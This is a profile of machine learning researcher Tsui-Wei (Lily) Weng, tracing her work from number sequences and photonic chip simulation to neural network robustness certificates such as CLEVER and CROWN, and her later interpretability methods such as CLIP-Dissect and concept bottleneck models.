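# Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng: from neural network robustness at MIT to interpretability at UC San Diego

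## Who is Lily Weng, and what did she study before neural networks?

Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng is a machine learning researcher and assistant professor in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute at the University of California San Diego. She is also affiliated with the computer science and engineering department and directs the Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab. (Lilian Weng, formerly of OpenAI, is a different person.) Her best-known early work, from her doctorate at MIT, measures how much an input to a neural network can change before the network's answer changes. At San Diego, she has also begun studying how to explain what happens inside these networks. According to her faculty profile, UC San Diego's *Lily Weng*, her group has developed automated tools for doing this at scale.

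Weng's first publication, in 2010, was about number sequences, and her first papers on neural networks appeared in 2018. She gives the dates of her degrees on her homepage, and most of the rest of this history comes from her list of publications.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, National Taiwan University |
| 2013 | Master's degree in electrical engineering, National Taiwan University |
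| 2014 | First conference paper from MIT, on silicon photonics |
| 2018 | First papers on the robustness of neural networks |
| 2020 | Doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science, MIT |
| After the doctorate | One year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, then UC San Diego |

She also held research internships at Google DeepMind, IBM Research and Mitsubishi Electric Research Lab before San Diego.

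### The basic ideas

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs receives each photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so a color photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high becomes 150,528 numbers. These go to a first layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations from one layer feed the next, and the last layer produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", the higher of which determines the network's answer.

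Suppose the network correctly labels a photograph "cat", and someone alters the pixel values by amounts too small to see, each chosen to raise the "dog" score slightly. Because there are 150,528 numbers to adjust, these small increases can add up to a large one and flip the label. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Chen (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning Models and Their Applications*, a thesis from the same MIT department, points out that such a change can completely overturn a model's output, which makes it a security problem. Robustness is how much an input can change before the network's answer changes. The minimum distortion for this photograph is the size of the smallest change that flips its label from "cat" to "dog", and a larger minimum distortion means a more robust answer.

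Interpretability is research into why the network answered "cat". One neuron might activate for pointed ears, another for grass. Many existing methods highlight the pixels that mattered most to the answer. In UC San Diego's *Making everyday AI safe and trustworthy*, Weng objects that this leaves out how the model processes the information. A heat map that highlights the ears could come from a network that has learned something like the concept of an ear, or from one that has learned a texture that happens to occur there.

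### Number sequences and a circuit-board filter

At National Taiwan University Weng had two advisers in quite different subjects. Tzong-Lin Wu advised her on microwave circuits and Peter Shiue, a mathematician at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, on combinatorics. (The university now lists her San Diego lab among the places where its own students can do research internships, as National Taiwan University's *Lily Weng* shows.)

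The mathematics concerns sequences in which each term depends on the two before it, according to a fixed rule:

aₙ = p·aₙ₋₁ + q·aₙ₋₂

This is a linear recurrence of order 2. With p = q = 1 and starting values 0 and 1, the rule gives the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. With p = 2 and q = 1 it gives the Pell numbers 0, 1, 2, 5, 12, 29, which turn up as denominators in the best fractions for approximating √2. Applied naively, the rule reaches the thousandth term only by way of the 999 before it, so mathematicians look for a direct formula. Before Weng joined them, He and Shiue (2009), in *On Sequences of Numbers and Polynomials Defined by Linear Recurrence Relations*, found a short way to get one. Let α and β be the two solutions of x² − px − q = 0. The rule then rearranges into

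aₙ − α·aₙ₋₁ = β·(aₙ₋₁ − α·aₙ₋₂)

The left-hand side is therefore β times its previous value, so it forms a geometric sequence. For the Fibonacci numbers, α is (1 + √5)/2, β is (1 − √5)/2, and the nth number is (αⁿ − βⁿ)/√5.

The same derivation works when p and q depend on a variable x, except that the terms are then polynomials. *Sequences of Numbers Meet the Generalized Gegenbauer-Humbert Polynomials* (He, Shiue and Weng, 2011) uses this to connect the number sequences to one large family of polynomials. For example, the Pell polynomials begin 1, 2x, 4x² + 1, and each later one is 2x times the previous one plus the one before that. At x = 1 their values begin 1, 2, 5, which are the Pell numbers, and at x = 1/2 they begin 1, 1, 2, which are the Fibonacci numbers. An identity proved once for the polynomials therefore holds for both sequences, which mathematicians usually treat separately.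 The paper derives formulas of this kind for the Fibonacci, Lucas, Pell and Jacobsthal numbers. Some of the formulas were new and others were already known, so a good part of the paper's value is in the single method that produces them all.

The sequel, *Hyperbolic Expressions of Polynomial Sequences and Parametric Number Sequences* (He, Shiue and Weng, 2014), kept q constant and rewrote the terms using powers of e. For the Chebyshev polynomials, which engineers use heavily in approximation, setting x = cosh θ turns α and β into e^θ and e^(−θ), and the nth polynomial becomes cosh nθ. Well-known identities then have hyperbolic counterparts.

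Her work with Wu was on filtering noise in fast digital circuits. These circuits often send each signal down a pair of lines at opposite voltages, and the receiver takes the difference, which cancels any interference that strikes both lines equally. In practice the pair is never perfectly balanced, and some unwanted signal, called common-mode noise, travels along both lines in step. A filter has to block this noise without harming the wanted signal, which occupies the same frequencies on the same two lines.

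Weng, Tsai and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis Model and Design of a Common-Mode Bandstop Filter (CM-BSF)*, solved this with a C-shaped pattern in the ground layer of an ordinary two-layer circuit board, beneath signal lines that wind back and forth. Opposite voltages on the two lines produce little return current in the ground, so the pattern hardly disturbs them. Common-mode noise does return through the ground, where the pattern obstructs it. Common-mode transmission drops to zero at two frequencies, which are close enough together to form one broad blocked band.

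They built the filter and measured it. Between 1.9 and 8.9 gigahertz, it cut common-mode noise by more than 10 decibels, to less than a tenth of its power. The wanted signal lost less than 3 decibels, or half its power, at frequencies up to 9 gigahertz. They also worked out an equivalent circuit and a formula for the two blocked frequencies, so other engineers could design a filter for a different band without trial and error.

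### Manufacturing errors in chips that carry light

Weng's first research at MIT was with Luca Daniel, later her doctoral adviser, whose group simulated circuits with uncertain parameters. She worked on silicon photonic chips, which move data as light along waveguides, strips of silicon a few hundred nanometers wide. These chips offer more bandwidth than electrical wiring and use less power. But etching never reproduces a design exactly, and errors of a few nanometers are enough to change how light travels. Since fabrication is expensive, designers want to predict how much the performance of the finished chips will vary around the intended performance.

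The usual way to find out is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random dimensions, simulates the device, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Polynomial chaos methods are faster. They approximate the device's output by a weighted sum of polynomials in the uncertain dimensions. A modest number of simulations is enough to determine the weights, and evaluating the sum then takes almost no computation. Most of these methods assumed that the dimensions vary independently or follow a correlated bell curve, which a simple change of variables makes independent. But the dimensions of two walls shaped by the same etching step may be correlated without following a bell curve.

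Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty quantification of silicon photonic devices with correlated and non-Gaussian random parameters*, took on that harder case. They described the errors by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves that can approximate any measured distribution. The mathematical obstacle is that the method needs orthogonal functions, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the distribution of errors. That property is what lets each weight be calculated by itself. For independent dimensions, multiplying one-variable polynomials together gives orthogonal functions, and for dependent ones it does not. In 2004 Soize and Ghanem had proposed a repair, which is to multiply each product by

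√( p₁(ξ₁) · p₂(ξ₂) / p(ξ₁, ξ₂) )

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two uncertain dimensions, p is their true joint density, and p₁ and p₂ are the densities of each taken alone. Hardly anyone had used the idea, because it was awkward to compute. Weng and colleagues supplied a practical procedure. It builds the one-variable polynomials by a recurrence, each from the two before it, picks a small grid of error values, runs the device simulator only at those points, and calculates the weights from the results. (A rule that makes each term from the previous two is also what the Taiwan papers had studied, though this one is standard in numerical analysis and need not have come from there.)

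Their test case was a directional coupler, two waveguides so close together that light passes from one to the other. The fraction that crosses over a length z is sin²(δz), where δ depends on the width of the waveguides and the gap between them. In the design, the waveguides were 400 nanometers wide and 200 nanometers apart, which gives δ = 0.11 per micrometer. They treated the positions of the inner and outer walls as the uncertain quantities.

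| Method | Simulator runs | Mean of δ | Standard deviation of δ | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 100 | 0.102156 | 0.003314 | 58 |
| Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 0.102074 | 0.003152 | 580 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 0.102055 | 0.003097 | 5,800 |
| Weng and colleagues | 81 | 0.102083 | 0.003096 | 105 |

Weng and colleagues report a speedup of about 55 times, based on the last two rows. The shorter conference version, *Fast Stochastic Simulation of Silicon Waveguide with Non-Gaussian Correlated Process Variations* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), gives a speedup of 57 times. The speedup is smaller when a designer needs less accuracy. A thousand Monte Carlo runs are enough to get the standard deviation to within 2 percent, and the new method is between five and six times faster than those runs.

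The simulation also showed how small errors in a coupler's dimensions can cause a larger error in its output. On average, the simulated waveguides were 15 nanometers (about 4 percent) too wide, and the gap between them was 12.5 nanometers (about 6 percent) too narrow. With those errors, a coupler designed to pass half the light would pass about 44 percent. Weng and colleagues did not measure the errors in a factory. They chose a distribution they considered reasonable for current fabrication and checked their answer against another simulation, so the results are evidence about the algorithm but only weak evidence about any real production line.

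They also acknowledged that the sum sometimes needed many terms even though δ varied smoothly, because the square-root factor can itself be strongly curved. Zheng Zhang, who had contributed equally with Weng to the 2015 paper, later replaced that factor. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Electronic and Photonic ICs with Non-Gaussian Correlated Process Variations*, Cui and Zhang (2018) describe the older functions as non-smooth, numerically unstable and lacking a direct formula for the mean or variance. The functions they use instead are true polynomials. They report that their method ran 2,500 to 3,000 times faster than Monte Carlo on circuits with 19 to 57 uncertain parameters.

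Weng's earlier work and her study of neural networks seem to address much the same problem. A coupler and an image classifier both turn inputs into an output, and because the inputs never exactly match what the designer had in mind, someone needs to know how much the output can change. This connection is an inference. On an older page, *Welcome to Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng’s Homepage!*, Weng lists combinatorics, microwave circuits, photonics and neural network robustness one after another but does not say that one led to the next.

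The techniques can hardly have transferred unchanged. Nine grid points in each of two dimensions require 81 simulations. Ten dimensions would require about 3.5 billion, and a photograph has 150,528 dimensions. The photonics work also asks what happens when errors fall at random, whereas an adversary looks for the single worst change, which random sampling might never find. Weng's publications from 2017 fall between these two kinds of problem. That year she presented two workshop papers on robust statistics, one of them with Daniel and Rahul Mazumder on least trimmed squares, a way of fitting a line to data while leaving out the points that fit worst. The title describes its solutions as being "to certifiable optimality", meaning that they come with a proof that no better fit exists. A large part of her doctoral thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (2020), concerns related proofs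 about what a change to the input cannot do. The thesis covers both adversarial and non-adversarial changes.

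## What did her work at MIT and with IBM show about robustness?

In her 2020 thesis, Weng set out to measure robustness without relying on any particular attack. Researchers usually tested a neural network by attacking it and reporting how large a change the attack needed. Suppose an attack changes the photograph's label from "cat" to "dog" with a change of size 1. The minimum distortion is then at most 1, but it could be 0.1 if the attack missed a smaller change that also works. To call the photograph safe, one needs to know a distance within which no change can flip the label.

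The largest such distance is the minimum distortion, but computing it exactly is practical only for very small networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, a 2017 verification program, could take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons. The thesis covers five faster methods. CLEVER estimates a safe distance, while Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert prove that a distance is safe. PROVEN proves that a distance is safe with a stated probability.

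### CLEVER: estimating a safe distance

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, began with the margin, which is the network's score for its own answer minus its score for a rival class. The label flips when a margin reaches zero. If "cat" leads "dog" by 2, and this lead can shrink by at most 4 for each unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can produce "dog". The 4 is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in a region around the photograph. Each rival class has its own margin and its own constant, and the safe distance is the smallest of the ratios:

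safe distance = minimum over rival classes j of ( f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀) ) / L_j

Here x₀ is the input, f_c is the score for the network's answer, f_j is the score for rival class j, and L_j is the Lipschitz constant for that pair. The distance also cannot exceed the radius of the region in which L_j holds. Hein and Andriushchenko had proved this kind of bound for smooth functions in 2017. Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. With the true value of L_j, the formula gives a robustness certificate.

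Finding L_j is the hard part. It equals the largest gradient size in the region, where the gradient lists the rates at which the margin changes with each input number. A computer can quickly calculate the gradient at one point, but it cannot search a region with 150,528 dimensions. Weng and colleagues therefore sampled 1,024 random points, kept the largest gradient size, and repeated this 500 times to get 500 maxima.

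The true maximum is probably larger than any of these, since random points are unlikely to hit the steepest spot. To estimate how much larger, Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict floods worse than any on record. According to its central theorem, if the maxima of larger and larger random samples settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Distributions in one family, the reverse Weibull, have an upper limit. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and used its upper limit as L_j.

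Because L_j is in the denominator, an estimate that is too low makes the network look safer than it is. In the example above, an estimate of 2.5 instead of 4 would give a safe distance of 0.8. A change of size 0.6 might then flip the label even though it is smaller than the estimated safe distance.

They tested eleven networks: four trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), four on small color photographs (CIFAR-10) and three on large photographs (ImageNet). For comparison, they ran a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner on the same images. The ImageNet results below are for randomly chosen target classes. Sizes are Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

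| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average change the attack needed | Images where the score was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

CLEVER scores also mostly matched the attack's results on defenses. On CIFAR-10, for example, one defense raised both the score and the size of the change the attack needed, and another lowered both.

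Some of the scores were certainly too high. An attack cannot succeed with less than the minimum distortion, so a score above the distortion used in a successful attack cannot be a safe distance. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small on Inception-v3. It was larger on a digit network that capped each neuron's output, where the average score was 2.57 and the attack needed an average distortion of only 1.92.

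### Goodfellow's objection

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He had co-authored the 2013 paper that reported adversarial examples in neural networks. His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary, fragile network, which moves each pixel value to the nearest of about 255 levels. The picture hardly changes, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But a rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every point that CLEVER could sample, and the network appears extremely robust. Extreme value theory can't correct this, because it extrapolates from the sampled gradients, which are all zero.

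CLEVER's theory does exclude functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which the theory allows. By making the ramps narrower, he could make the chance of sampling one as small as he liked. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradient gives no useful information about how fragile a network is. Some defenses mask gradients on purpose to frustrate attacks, but masking can also happen by accident when a computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero. Finally, Goodfellow argued that CLEVER cannot detect masking, so a user cannot know whether to believe a good score.

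Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they meant CLEVER for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about a rounding step can skip it when calculating gradients, since the rounded picture nearly matches the original. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with coarse color rounding and JPEG compression, two defenses that mask gradients. For random target classes, the average CLEVER score was 0.356 without a defense, 0.262 with rounding and 0.278 with compression, so masking no longer inflated the score. They added that they use the network's raw outputs, which avoids the flat gradients that often appear when a network converts them to probabilities.

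This deals with the rounding example if the designer knows about the step and has a good substitute for it, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. The reply helps much less with masking that nobody has noticed, such as masking from saturated neurons deep in the network. It also treats the objection as partly about outsiders who estimate gradients from a network's outputs, but the exact gradient of Goodfellow's staircase is zero too. His first point still holds, since the score remains an estimate.

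### Fast-Lin and CROWN: proving a safe distance

The same group improved on this with Fast-Lin, which gives real certificates. A ReLU network uses only multiplication and addition, except for the bend at zero in each ReLU. Without the bends, the margin would be a linear function of the pixels, and a simple formula would give its smallest value in any region. Weng and colleagues remove each bend by enclosing the neuron's output between two parallel lines.

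If a neuron's incoming sum z can range from −1 to 3 as the input changes, Fast-Lin's lines are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75.

| z | Lower line | True output | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

When a neuron's range, from l to u, crosses zero, the slope is u/(u − l). A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero is linear over that range, so it needs no lines.

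Fast-Lin works out the ranges layer by layer, starting from the permitted change in the input. It then replaces each bending neuron with its lower line where the neuron adds to the margin and its upper line where it subtracts. This gives a linear function of the pixels that is never above the true margin. Suppose this function equals 2 at the original photograph and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 5. If each pixel can change by at most 0.3, the margin is at least 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5. That is above zero, so no such change can flip the label. Fast-Lin then tries larger and smaller changes until it finds the largest one it can certify.

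The table gives average results for MNIST networks, with the size of a perturbation measured by the largest change to any one pixel. Reluplex could find the exact minimum perturbation only for the two smallest networks.

| Network | Fast-Lin certificate | CLEVER score | Exact minimum distortion | Change the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
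| 3 layers of 20 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.071 | unknown | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.022 | 0.072 | unknown | 0.148 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.079 | unknown | 0.130 |

On the small networks, the certificates were 2.5 to 3 times smaller than the true values, and Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. CLEVER's estimates were closer and on average stayed below the true values, which is the best evidence in its favor. Nobody could repeat that check on the large networks CLEVER was built for. On those networks, the true value lies between the certified value and the one found by attack, and the ratio between those two grows from about 4 with two layers to about 16 with four. Each layer's lines add some slack that carries into the next layer's ranges, so a certificate can be small because the network is fragile or because the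 proof is loose.

Some looseness is probably unavoidable. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the minimum distortion, where n is the number of neurons and distortion is measured as the sum of the changes to all the pixels. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. This result concerns the worst possible networks, and ordinary ones may be easier. A corollary about running time assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis, so the corollary is no longer supported, but the main theorem does not depend on the hypothesis.

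Later the same year, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which no longer requires the two lines to be parallel. Any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU, and CROWN picks the one that leaves the smallest area between that line and the ReLU. With slope a, that area is (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2, so the best slope is always 0 or 1. CROWN uses 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise. For the range from −1 to 3, the lower line becomes z itself, which cuts the area from 1.5 to 0.5. CROWN also handles neurons that follow smooth curves, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

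The certificates grew by up to 26 percent with less than twice the computing time. They were still very small, averaging 0.00169 per pixel for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. If pixel values span a range of 1, as they do in the CLEVER experiments, this is less than half the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

### Convolutional networks and random noise

Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Fast-Lin and CROWN could handle a convolutional layer only by writing it out as one very large table of weights. In *CNN-Cert*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) carried the bounding lines directly through the convolution, which made certification up to 17 times faster than with Fast-Lin. They also derived bounds for other common components, such as pooling layers and residual blocks.

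PROVEN deals with random noise instead of an adversary, which is closer to Weng's earlier question about manufacturing errors in photonic chips. It uses the same linear function that lies below the margin. An adversary can push every pixel in its worst direction, so the function can drop by the permitted change ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. But independent random errors partly cancel each other. With 10,000 coefficients of size 0.01, an adversary can lower the function by 100ε. By a standard inequality, independent symmetric random noise within the same limits lowers it by more than about 4.3ε with a probability below 1 in 10,000.

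The gains in practice were far smaller than this suggests, because the lines must still enclose every neuron over the whole of the larger region. In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that accepting 99.99 percent confidence instead of certainty raised the certified size by 76 percent on a two-layer MNIST network and by 11 percent on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

### The collaboration with IBM

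Luca Daniel co-wrote all these papers. Huan Zhang contributed equally with Weng to CLEVER, its extensions, Fast-Lin and CROWN. He and Cho-Jui Hsieh, who also co-wrote those four papers, were at UC Davis and then UCLA. Akhilan Boopathy, the first author of CNN-Cert, was at MIT.

The main link to IBM was Pin-Yu Chen, who worked on every paper here except Fast-Lin. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Pin-Yu Chen* describes him as a principal research scientist at IBM who leads projects at the lab, a joint venture of the company and the university. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lab partly funded Weng and Daniel, and its website lists the CLEVER paper by Weng and colleagues among its publications. Weng gives MIT as her affiliation on all these papers, and on the CLEVER extensions she adds IBM Research, where she also interned. She later spent a year at the joint lab.

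IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world* compares this kind of work to crash tests and safety certification for cars, and mentions CLEVER in its paragraph on certification. That overstates what CLEVER does, which is closer to a crash test. Weng (2024) calls CLEVER a robustness "evaluation" in her own summary in *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning*, and uses "certify" for CNN-Cert.

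### CROWN since 2018

Zhang continued the work on CROWN and now advises the team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that develops its successor, α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists CROWN as the first in the series of methods behind α,β-CROWN. The newer program uses an optimizer to choose the slopes that CROWN set by a fixed rule. When the bounds are too loose to settle a question, it splits the problem into cases. For instance, splitting the neuron above at zero gives one case with z from −1 to 0, where the output is exactly 0, and another with z from 0 to 3, where it is exactly z, so that neuron no longer needs the lines. Splitting many neurons can produce a huge number of cases, but a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*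 (2026), a tutorial on using the program to verify control systems.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first of 13 programs, with 2,344.0 points to 2,278.6 for the runner-up, Vibecheck. They do not list Weng among the team members.

They also give results for six image classifiers that one of the organizers had trained to be easier to certify. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, including 14 percent of those for one network. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the best CIFAR-10 network classified 84 percent of the test images correctly and had certificates for 66 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, the best network classified only 57 percent correctly and had certificates for 35 percent.

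## What has her lab at UC San Diego found about explaining neural networks?

Weng probably became an assistant professor at UC San Diego in about 2021, after her year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Her speaker profile on Underline, a website for conference talks, dates her doctorate to August 2020. UC San Diego's *Five New Faculty Members Join the Ranks at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science* does not list her among the 2022–23 arrivals, which is consistent with an earlier start. Her institute and the San Diego Supercomputer Center have since become part of a new Halıcıoğlu School of Data Science and Computing, according to UC San Diego's *$125 Million in Combined Giving Establishes the Halıcıoğlu School of Data Science*.

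In her 2024 summary, Weng divides her research into robustness and interpretability. The robustness work continues her research from MIT and now includes agents that learn by trial and error. The lab also studies the safety of language models, including how to recognize harmful requests.

The students Tuomas Oikarinen, Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Chung-En Sun led the main interpretability papers. Oikarinen, Srivastava and Yan list the computer science and engineering department as their affiliation, and it is Weng's second affiliation.

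### CLIP-Dissect: finding words for neurons

A neuron explanation describes in a few words what makes a neuron activate. Earlier methods for producing these explanations needed a lot of human labor. Network Dissection, from 2017, compares a neuron's activations with images in which people have labeled every pixel, so it can find only the concepts they labeled. MILAN, from 2022, learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote for other neurons.

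Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, needed no such labels. They used CLIP, an existing model trained on images and their captions, which can score how well any image matches any text. Their method, presented at a conference in 2023, has three steps:

1. Run a set of images through the network and record how strongly the neuron activates on each.
2. Have CLIP score the same images against a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English.
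3. Pick the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Image | Neuron's activation | CLIP score for "dog" | CLIP score for "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Empty lawn | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Parked car | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The explanation is "dog", because its scores are high for the two images that activate the neuron and low for the other two.

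With thousands of images, the way of measuring the match makes a big difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the last layer of a ResNet-50 network, where each of the 1,000 neurons stands for one ImageNet class, so they could check the answers. Cosine similarity, which compares the two columns over all the images, picked the right class name for only 16 percent of the neurons. They think it gives too much weight to images that do not activate the neuron. Their best measure uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most:

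score(word) = log P(word | top images) − log P(word)

The first term is high if CLIP gives the word a high probability for all those images. The second term subtracts how well the word fits that layer's neurons in general, so a vague word that fits most of them gets no advantage. This measure gave the right name for 95 percent of the neurons.

The method can find concepts that don't appear in the images it uses. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no birds in it, it named the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. CLIP's scores for "heron" apparently rise and fall with the heron neuron's activation even on pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

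Neurons in the middle of a network are harder to explain, and there are no official answers to check the explanations against. Oikarinen and Weng judged the explanations of 500 random neurons and found 65.5 percent to be a good match. That figure is a better guide to ordinary use than the 95 percent, although it depends on their judgment. The gain in speed is clearer. Explaining five layers of ResNet-50 took 3 minutes 50 seconds on their hardware, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection.

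They also used the method to study how neurons connect. A last-layer neuron's strongest connections were often to neurons with similar explanations, so some neurons one layer earlier already detect something close to a whole class. But across all 2 million connections, the correlation between connection strength and similarity of explanations was only 0.12.

CLIP-Dissect ignores where in an image a neuron activates, which makes simple patterns harder to identify. It also depends on what CLIP learned in training, so it may fail on specialized images, such as astronomical ones. A single word cannot explain a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

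### Concept bottleneck models without labels

CLIP-Dissect explains an existing network, while a concept bottleneck model has explanations built in. The model first scores human-readable concepts, then predicts from those scores alone. The original 2020 version needed people to label the training images for every concept.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for that work. Oikarinen did the research as an intern at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The team got the concepts by asking the language model GPT-3 to list each class's important features, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted concepts that were too long, too close to a class name, too close to another concept or absent from the training images. Without the class-name filter, the model could give circular explanations, such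 as using the concept "cat" to explain why it classified a picture as a cat.

The next step reverses CLIP-Dissect, which starts with a neuron and looks for a matching concept. This step starts with a concept and trains a new neuron until its activations match CLIP's scores for that concept. The researchers measure the match by cosine similarity, after rescaling both sets of numbers and cubing them. An image three standard deviations above average then counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above counts as 1, so the strongest examples matter most. They drop any neuron that still matches its concept poorly. On ImageNet, all the filters together cut the number of concepts from about 9,100 to about 4,400.

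Finally, the model learns a weight for each concept in each class, with most weights forced to zero, so about 25 to 35 concepts remain per class. On ImageNet, "citrus fruit" counts toward both "orange" and "lemon", and color distinguishes the two. Each concept contributes its score times its weight to a prediction, so a user can see exactly how the last step works.

The table compares accuracy with an ordinary network, and with an ordinary network whose last layer has equally few weights.

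| Dataset | Ordinary network | Ordinary, few weights | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CUB (bird species) | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On ImageNet, the model loses about 4 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly 2 of them come from limiting the number of weights, and the rest from using concepts.

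In return, people can correct the model by hand. It misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because it gave "a hat" a high score, and setting that score to zero corrected the prediction. Changing ten of the 4.5 million weights in the last layer fixed 38 predictions on the ImageNet validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. The overall gain is tiny, but networks can't usually be repaired this way.

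Oikarinen and colleagues advised using human labels in fields such as medicine, where CLIP may do poorly. Another option is to replace CLIP with a version trained on medical images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), by an outside group, does this for chest X-rays, using a similar method described in its appendix.

### When concept scores contain more than their names suggest

A concept bottleneck model is only as understandable as its concept scores. In 2021, two groups of researchers reported that the scores can contain information unrelated to their names, a problem called leakage. The Label-free model, for example, had a concept called "loud music". A photograph can't show sound, but the score could still help the model if it happened to track something else in the picture.

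Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that meaningless "concepts" can keep all the information in a network's summary of an image. Suppose the network summarizes each image in two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless concepts have the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Half the sum of the scores is z₁, and half their difference is z₂. The last layer can therefore do everything it could have done with the original numbers, whatever names the concepts have.

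The same holds for random concepts in general. If the network summarizes an image in d numbers and the model has k random concepts, the average squared error in copying a linear classifier is at most

λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

Here w is the classifier's list of weights and λ measures how much the d numbers vary. ResNet-50 uses 2,048 numbers, and the Label-free ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts, well above the number of random concepts that would be enough. That model's concepts were not random, and each class used only a few of them. But high accuracy alone is no evidence that the concepts match their names.

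Srivastava and colleagues responded in two ways. They checked the concepts against the images, using an object detector that draws a box around anything described in words. If the detector finds no "red beak" in any training image, the concept goes. Otherwise, its findings become the labels for training. They also proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. The following results allow five per class:

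| Dataset | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

The ImageNet and CUB results use ResNet networks, and the CIFAR-10 results use CLIP's image network. VLG-CBM is clearly better than the lab's earlier model, and on ImageNet it comes within 3 points of the ordinary network. But on the bird images in CUB, random concepts beat the Label-free model and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM, so a limit of five concepts reduces leakage but does not stop it.

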